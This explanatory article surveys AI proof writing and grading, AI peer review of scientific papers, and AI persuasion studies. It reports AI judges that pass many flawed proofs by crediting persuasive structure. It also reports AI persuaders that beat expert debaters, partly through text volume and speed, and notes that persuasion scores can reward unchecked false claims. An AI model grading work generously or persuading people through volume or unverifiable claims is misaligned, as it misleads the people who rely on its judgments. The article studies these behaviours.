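Each step in a mathematical proof must follow from accepted premises or earlier steps, and a single step that doesn't can leave the conclusion unproved. There is usually a definite answer to whether a step follows, so proofs are a cleaner test of reasoning than news comments or political essays.

### Full marks at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which students under 20 write proofs for six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. In 2024, a Google system solved four of the six problems but took two to three days, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

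In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media firm RedNote, each announced that its AI system had earned full marks on that year's problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks. After the contestants had taken the exam, the companies received the problems and had to answer within a time limit. RedNote says the rules also banned human help.

The official scoreboard confirms the seven human scores, but the AI scores come from the companies themselves. RedNote says it submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading, but The Standard quotes no organiser confirming the result. Deedy Das, an American investor, said on LinkedIn that four other AI models scored 42 when he gave them the problems. These claims make it likely that some systems solved all six problems, but none of them independently confirms it.

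Results vary more on university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour et al., 2026) tested five models on writing proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training graded the proofs and passed those that were complete apart from minor gaps in the explanation. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%.

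The scores depended heavily on the field. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem about differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models do well when a proof follows a standard method and badly when they must construct something new, such as a counterexample. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed this gap.

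### Proofs of open problems

Graders can check answers to contest problems and textbook exercises against known solutions, but open research problems have none. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published the results it judged significant. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and the company warned that some of the others could contain errors.

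OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. One had a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, that invalidated a central argument. The other two relied on the same work. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

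Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but the true error rate may be higher because few people have read most of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

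Readers also disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. Both could be right, since a badly written proof can still be correct.

OpenAI is withholding a later result entirely. On 26 October, it announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outside mathematicians can't check the claim.

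### A proof that all horses are the same colour

Expert readers are scarce, so it would help if models could check proofs, not just write them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts and being told that one of the best-known results was "a serious hallucination". Whether to believe that verdict depends on how well models check proofs.

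A well-known false proof that all the horses in any group are the same colour shows what checking involves. It uses induction, which proves a claim for the number 1 and then proves that if the claim holds for any number, it also holds for the next.

1. A group of one horse obviously has only one colour.
2. Suppose the claim is true for every group of *n* horses, and take a group of *n* + 1.
3. Leave out the last horse. The remaining *n* horses are the same colour, by step 2.
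4. Put it back and leave out the first horse. The remaining *n* horses are again the same colour.
5. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so all *n* + 1 horses are the same colour.

The flaw is in step 5, which assumes that some horses in the middle belong to both groups. With two horses, the first group contains only the first horse and the second group only the second, so nothing links their colours. A checker who only points out that the conclusion is obviously false hasn't found this flaw, and objecting to step 1 or to induction in general would be a false positive.

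Step 5 works for three or more horses, so if any two horses really were the same colour, the rest of the argument would correctly show that all horses were. The proof fails because the step doesn't work for two horses, which the wording makes easy to overlook. To find this error, a checker has to test the step on the smallest numbers instead of asking whether it sounds reasonable.

### How a model grades a proof

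A model that grades a proof usually receives the problem, the proof and scoring instructions. It may also receive a correct solution and a rubric, which lists the steps that earn or lose points. The model writes an assessment and gives a score, which researchers then compare with human experts' scores.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 attempts at olympiad-style problems that experts had scored from 0 to 7. The judge models received a reference solution and could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass. Grayzel combined the verdicts of three inexpensive models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. A proof passed under the unanimous rule only if all three models passed it, and under majority vote if at least two did.

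Precision and recall here are measured for passes rather than flagged flaws, and the human grades are treated as correct. The counts in the table are calculated from Grayzel's figures.

| | Precision | Recall | Proofs passed | Passed by the judges but failed by humans | Failed by the judges but passed by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.855 | 0.777 | 310 | 45 | 76 |
| Majority vote | 0.744 | 0.912 | 418 | 107 | 30 |

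Compared with majority vote, requiring unanimity removed more than half of the flawed proofs that passed, but it rejected more than twice as many good proofs. Unanimity is therefore better suited to a mathematician deciding which proofs to rely on, and majority vote to finding promising ideas to read more closely. Humans had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed unanimously.

The unanimous judges agreed with humans on 87.9% of the proofs. A program that failed every proof would have agreed on 65.9%, because most of the attempts were bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

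κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Humans passed 34.1% of the proofs and the unanimous judges passed 31.0%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both pass 0.341 × 0.310 of the proofs and both fail 0.659 × 0.690, for a total agreement of about 56%. They agreed on 87.9%, so kappa is (0.879 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.72. The program that failed every proof would have a kappa of 0.

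More expensive models were not clearly better at grading proofs. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with humans 85.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 87.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grading the sample cost $32.45 with Claude and $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B. But Claude's scores followed the order of the human scores more closely, so it may be better at ranking proofs by quality.

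### Are the models too generous?

In QEDBench, they usually were. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models grade the university-level proofs, which the human experts had also graded. The table shows three of the models. "Flawed" proofs are those the experts failed, and the last two figures in the final column are calculated from the others.

| | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
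|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 passed two in five of the flawed proofs and failed one in eight of the good ones. Its overall pass rate was the closest to the human one only because these mistakes partly cancelled out. Gonzalez and colleagues consider GPT-5.2 Pro the strongest judge, but it still passed more than a third of the flawed proofs.

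Many of these proofs were nearly right. In some, the model confused two ways in which a sequence of functions can converge to a limit. In another proof, it assumed without justification that a network of points and lines was finite, and in a third it ignored the requirement that the network be connected. As in the mistake about the horses, these arguments work only under an assumption that the proof doesn't establish. Human graders took off points for missing assumptions and broken links between steps, whereas the AI judges often gave credit for a persuasive structure. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, although the link was weak.

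Some judges were too harsh in certain fields. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs down for skipping routine steps, though experts often accept such proofs. Stricter instructions didn't solve either problem. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a more demanding rubric, its agreement with the experts hardly changed.

The October 2026 study *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested finer distinctions. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as applying a lemma (an intermediate result) without justification. This gave them 48 solutions, which two people graded from 0 to 7.

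They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The kappa between the two human graders was 0.76. They gave the same grade only 58% of the time, but were within one point 85% of the time.

No model reached a score of 0.70, even when given a marking scheme and a reference solution. Without them, the best score was 0.53. A model with no reference solution has to work out what a correct proof would need, as it would for any new theorem.

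Most of the models with detailed results graded too generously. Even with the marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 2.24 points too many out of seven, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.35. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. The averages come from only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little.

Ospanov and colleagues reduced the generosity by having the model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair those grades were. Gemini 3 Pro's excess fell to 0.34 points, and its agreement with humans rose from 0.45 to 0.63. This may work because evaluating a proposed grade is easier than producing one, much as people are better at criticising arguments than at producing them. But the method needs a reference solution, so it can't yet help with new theorems.

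*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked judge models to score correct and incorrect solutions to research problems without a reference. GPT-OSS-120B rated a correct solution above an incorrect one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to about 80% when the researchers gave each solution to a model as a worked example and measured how much it helped with closely related problems whose answers were known. A judge that is wrong this often can help people decide what to read first, but GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict of "hallucination" is weak evidence that the proof is wrong.

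### Proofs a computer can check

Lean checks proofs without relying on a judge's opinion. A person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks each step against fixed logical rules. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof.

The argument about horses would fail this check. To show that the first and last horses are the same colour, Lean would require a proof that some horse belongs to both groups, and when there are only two horses, no horse does. Confident wording wouldn't help, because the kernel checks only the formal steps.

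Readers therefore don't have to trust the author, whether a famous mathematician or a model that often makes mistakes, but they do have to trust the kernel and check that the author hasn't avoided the hard part. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article from the technology company noze, describes two ways to avoid it. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which tells Lean to accept it for now, or add the disputed claim as an axiom. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on.

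Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts a long time, but models have made it much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

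### Did Lean check the right theorem?

Like the theorem provers that teams used on syllogisms, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Someone could write a theorem called "all horses are the same colour" that assumes any two horses are the same colour. Lean would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption. Only a reader who examined the statement would notice that it was much weaker than its name suggests.

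Mistakes like this happen by accident too. On the Lean community's chat forum, a reader noticed that one of OpenAI's formal algebra problems used *f* where it should have used *g*, which made the problem much easier than the original. An OpenAI researcher replied that the proof was still valid for the statement as written, and that student contractors had translated the problems.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to the Hindustan Times. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean hasn't checked the written argument.

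Some developers try to make the two versions match from the start. The start-up Axiom pairs human-readable proofs with Lean versions, and peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of its work, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

Experts still examine results that come with a Lean proof. In October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. It released the written argument and a Lean version. Three specialists are coordinating the review, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia.

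## Finding errors in scientific papers

A scientific paper is an argument too, but nobody can check a whole paper the way Lean checks a proof. A paper's conclusion depends on measurements, statistical methods and earlier research, and a mistake in any of them can undermine it. Before publishing a paper, journals and conferences usually send it out for peer review, in which a few experts look for such mistakes and advise whether to accept it.

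### How many errors do human referees find?

One way to test reviewers is to plant errors in a paper and count how many they report. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made little difference.

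The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

Other trials had similar results. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another test, in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that the results of an invented study didn't support its conclusions.

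These figures are for referees working alone. Journals usually assign two or three to each paper, and together they would catch more errors. In the planted-error tests of AI described below, human referees weren't given the same papers, so three in ten is only a rough benchmark for the AI results.

### Scientists rate the reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with the reviews that human referees had written before publication. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the original manuscripts. The models could read supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, and could make up to five criticisms per paper.

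The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating them, each working on papers in their own specialty. They answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is it correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, how significant is it, on a scale from 0 to 2?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

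The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
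| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. In the last column, GPT-5.2 beat the best human by a margin unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best human, and all three clearly beat the worst.

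The five-criticism limit probably helped the models, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out the minor ones, while human reviews averaged almost nine and could point out typos. The best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that met all three standards and GPT-5.2 made 259, counting a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. An author would therefore have learned more from the best human review, but would have had more to read.

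The models' advantage was largest on significance, which is also where the scientists agreed least. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they chose the same level of significance only 60% of the time. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's whole reviews to be at least as good as the best human's on 48.6% of papers, and the other two models' on just under a third.

The models may also have seen the published papers and reviews during training, since these are public and the oldest date from 2020. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites only during web searches, which doesn't rule this out.

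### What the AI reviewers noticed

About 26% of the models' criticisms appeared in no human review. The scientists rated 82% of these new criticisms as correct, and 48% of the new criticisms met all three standards. So about 12% of all the models' criticisms were new and met all three standards (0.26 × 0.48 ≈ 0.12).

Many of the strengths the scientists described involved tedious work. The models checked statistical assumptions, compared sections of a paper and read the authors' code. In a paper on quantum physics, GPT-5.2 found that the main equation didn't match the algorithm, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted that they don't usually read the code because it takes too long.

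The scientists also wrote 260 comments about weaknesses, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 categories. Five of these account for almost three quarters of the comments:

- The model didn't know what was normal in the field (54 comments). GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The rater explained that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep this information internal.
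- It was too harsh or asked for work outside the paper's scope (46).
- It said that something was missing when the paper contained it (37). Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction over several lines and gave the equation.
- It repeated what the other AI reviewers had said (28).
- It was vague or long-winded and didn't say what to change (24).

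The criticism of the physics paper was accurate but unreasonable, whereas the criticism of the pollution study was false. Kim and colleagues attribute false criticisms like this to limited memory. When a model has too many files to hold at once, it summarises them and loses details.

### Planting errors for AI to find

Ratings can show whether a criticism is good, but not how many errors a reviewer missed. For that, researchers have returned to planting errors.

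*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested eleven AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. Some of the systems were the same model with different settings. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the errors, and Reviewer3, a commercial service, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

Litvak's first errors were too easy for the models to find, so he made some harder by deleting information. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, he removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful referee would ask whether they had tried several analyses and published only the one that worked.

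People find omissions difficult too. Referees of medical trials often detect important gaps but miss more than they find, according to research cited in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. A reader can notice a missing statement only by knowing what the paper should contain.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of them when it reviewed a whole paper at once, and 71.6% when it ran inside OpenAIReview. This program, from a University of Chicago lab, goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. It helped most with errors in prose, such as faulty reasoning, which readers may notice only by comparing distant parts of a paper.

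The number of errors an AI system finds also depends on its instructions. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, ranging from typos to conclusions that contradicted the abstract. With a one-sentence prompt to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. A detailed prompt raised Gemini's score to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. It raised the score of Claude Code, a programming agent, from 28.8% to 61.0%. Claude Code only read each paper and replied when given the short prompt, but with the detailed one it also wrote programs to check the numbers.

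In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each invalidating a key claim. AI models had to list the passages most likely to contain the error, and GPT-5's first ten guesses included the right one 39.1% of the time.

| | Field | Best system | Weakest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% | 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 71.6% | 12.3% |
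| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 70.6% | 1.1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81.1% | 1.7% |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 39.1% | 19.8% |

The lower scores in the last row may be due to harder errors, the ten-guess limit or the older models, all from 2025. In the other tests, the best systems caught well over twice the share of errors that the BMJ reviewers did, though on different papers.

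### Are real errors harder to find?

A planted error often contradicts the rest of the paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) gives the example of a paper that reports a 2.25-fold speed-up. If the experimenter changes the figure in the abstract to 2.5, the results section still gives the correct one, and a model can find the error just by comparing the two. An author who misunderstood how to measure speed would probably report the same wrong figure throughout, so a referee would need to understand the method to find the mistake.

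Experimenters also choose errors with a clear location and a definite answer. Real papers can have vaguer problems, such as an experiment that doesn't test the theory it is meant to test. Litvak adds that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, so a score of 71 out of 100 can't be converted into a share of real errors caught.

On the other hand, planted-error tests give no credit for finding genuine mistakes that the experimenter didn't know about.

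Google tested its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions (Jayaram, Tyler et al., *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, 2026). PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones and combines the results. It found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, found 55.2% in a single pass.

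This suggests that current systems can find serious mistakes in real papers. But the collection includes only errors that somebody had already noticed, which may be easier to find than those nobody has noticed yet. The models may also have read about some of the retractions during training, and PAT can use Google Search.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) searched for errors that nobody had reported. They used a checker based on GPT-5 to examine 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. For example, it found that one paper described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million.

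The researchers checked all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in five papers, and the checker caught 60%. If both rates held for the whole collection, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60). This estimate is rough because the sample included only papers with at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, and the checker may be better or worse at finding real errors than planted ones. Most of the mistakes were minor.

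### The cost of false alarms

Someone has to check every error that a tool reports, so a tool that finds more errors isn't necessarily more useful. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. Running it ten times would produce about 100 possible problems, and a person might have to check all of them to find one critical error.

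In the run where it caught 71 planted errors, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other comments probably identified genuine problems in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check them, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false positives using copies of the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the errors reported were clearly false. But the researchers first discarded tentative comments, which an author would still have had to read. As in proof grading, the systems had particular trouble with mathematics. When the leading models reported a mathematical problem, the report was false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues.

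Skepthical, a system the same team built, had low false-positive rates of 2.8% and 4.0%. But the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical flags were false, so Skepthical may have had an advantage over the other systems.

Nguyen and colleagues report that likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1 on a public version of OpenAIReview, and that most complaints were about false positives and trivial objections. Google offered PAT to authors before the deadlines of two computer science conferences. More than 90% of survey respondents found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

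Authors can find such a tool helpful despite its mistakes because they know their own papers and can quickly dismiss false alarms. One author told Google that PAT had found a simple bug the team had missed for months. An editor deciding whether to reject a paper knows it less well, so a false report of an error in the proof could get the paper rejected.

### Do several AI reviewers count as several opinions?

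A journal might try to reduce false alarms by asking several models to review a paper and trusting only the criticisms they all make. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each wrongly object to 10% of sound passages. If their mistakes are independent, all three will object to the same sound passage only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so a unanimous objection is strong evidence of an error. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%.

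AI reviewers are somewhere in between. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six models, which each missed between 28% and 67% of the planted errors. If their misses were independent, all six would have missed fewer than 1% of the errors, but they all missed 16.7%. Some errors are probably hard for any reviewer, but models with similar training may also tend to miss the same ones.

Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap more than human reviewers' do. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of pairs from two people.

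Part of this difference comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers make the same four criticisms, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. If they make the same nine, only 9 of 81 match, or 11%. But the scientists also complained about the repetition, so length doesn't explain the whole difference.

Using several models still finds more errors. Together, the six models in Nguyen's test caught 83.3% of the errors, 11.7 points more than the best one alone. But combining everything the models report also includes all their false positives. None of these figures measures how often models make the same false accusation, which an editor would need to know before trusting their agreement.

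Replacing one human referee with a model would reduce the variety of criticisms only a little, because a typical AI reviewer made 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human did. Replacing all the human referees would reduce it more, because the three models together made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, even though they commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that those reviewers had criticised.

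### Does the author's name matter?

Human referees tend to favour authors from prestigious institutions. Alharbi tested whether two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, do the same. The models reviewed 165 conference submissions with the authors' affiliations removed, changed to highly ranked universities, or changed to invented institutions with modest names. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of ten respectively, and Pixtral's varied just as little. The affiliations also didn't affect how many planted errors the models caught.

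These models were poor reviewers, though. They caught 12.1% of the planted errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. Half of their reviews of text-only manuscripts described figures they hadn't received. They gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1, including clear rejections that human referees had given 3.4.

Xi and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which language models favoured papers by well-known authors. The two findings may be compatible, since a famous researcher's name could influence a model more than a university's does. Alharbi also notes that models may treat the invented institutions, which were unfamiliar to them, differently from real ones with a poor reputation.

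## AI against champion debaters and canvassers

Unlike referees, who look for flaws in an argument, debaters and canvassers try to persuade people with one. Researchers have compared AI systems with people at persuasion too, first in staged debates and later in thousands of private text conversations, usually by measuring how far listeners changed their minds. A persuader can do well on that measure by reasoning better, but also by saying more or by making false claims that the listener has no time to check.

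### Project Debater

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued in public against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, about whether the government should subsidise preschool. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, describe how the system built its speeches:

1. Before any debate, it split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them.
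2. Given a topic, it searched for sentences containing relevant claims or evidence, ranked them and classified each as for or against.
3. It added general arguments that people had written or edited in advance. In a debate about banning something, for example, it could warn of a black market.
4. It listed claims the opponent might make, checked a transcript of the opponent's speech for them, and chose replies.
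5. It removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template.

Unlike a modern language model, Project Debater mostly assembled its speeches from sentences that people had written, so its arguments were sometimes beside the point. For example, it supported greater use of artificial insemination with arguments about livestock.

The side that gained more votes from the audience won the debate, but Project Debater had fewer people to win over. Before the speeches, 79% of the audience supported subsidies and 13% opposed them. Project Debater, which argued in favour, could therefore win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%.

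For a fairer comparison, Slonim and colleagues asked online workers to rate opening speeches on 78 topics without telling them who or what had produced each one. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic system, including one based on GPT-2, an early language model. It scored slightly but significantly lower than expert human debaters. The researchers tested its later speeches only against simple controls, not against people.

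In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim called the results "somewhat inferior on average" to those of experts. When the paper came out, Nature Asia noted that the system had yet to win a debate.

### Nearly 19,000 conversations

Language models have since changed the result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, preregistered all four experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data. They first released the study in June 2026 and later revised it.

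The first three experiments worked as follows:

1. A listener rates their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100.
2. The listener then has a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argues for the position. A computer assigns the partner at random, and nobody tells the listener which kind it is. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes.
3. The listener rates the position again.
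4. A control group chats with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead, and also rates the position before and after.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. If listeners who began at 40 ended at 53 on average, and similar people in the control group ended at 41, the effect would be 12 points.

The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to rely on information. The table compares them with the human groups.

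| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

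The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the fourth experiment, they and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade listeners to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had spent several years raising money for. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

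The setting may have favoured the AI. People couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. Text also removes the voice and physical presence that a canvasser may rely on. The study shows that AI can beat skilled people in text conversations with strangers, but the result may not carry over to a speech, a courtroom or a conversation with a friend.

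### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's opinion. They could also look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims.

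The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters improved by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance. The rest of the drop seems to have come from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment. The 6.0 comes from comparing the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the 4.6 in the table apparently averages the AI's results over several experiments.

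Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. It normally replied in under a second and wrote 294 words per message, while debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

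The AI only tied with its opponents when it wrote as little as they did. If it had won because it reasoned better, one would expect it to keep some of its lead. Its ability to produce a lot of text quickly was a real advantage, but a different one from finding better arguments.

### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the listeners again. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same positions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

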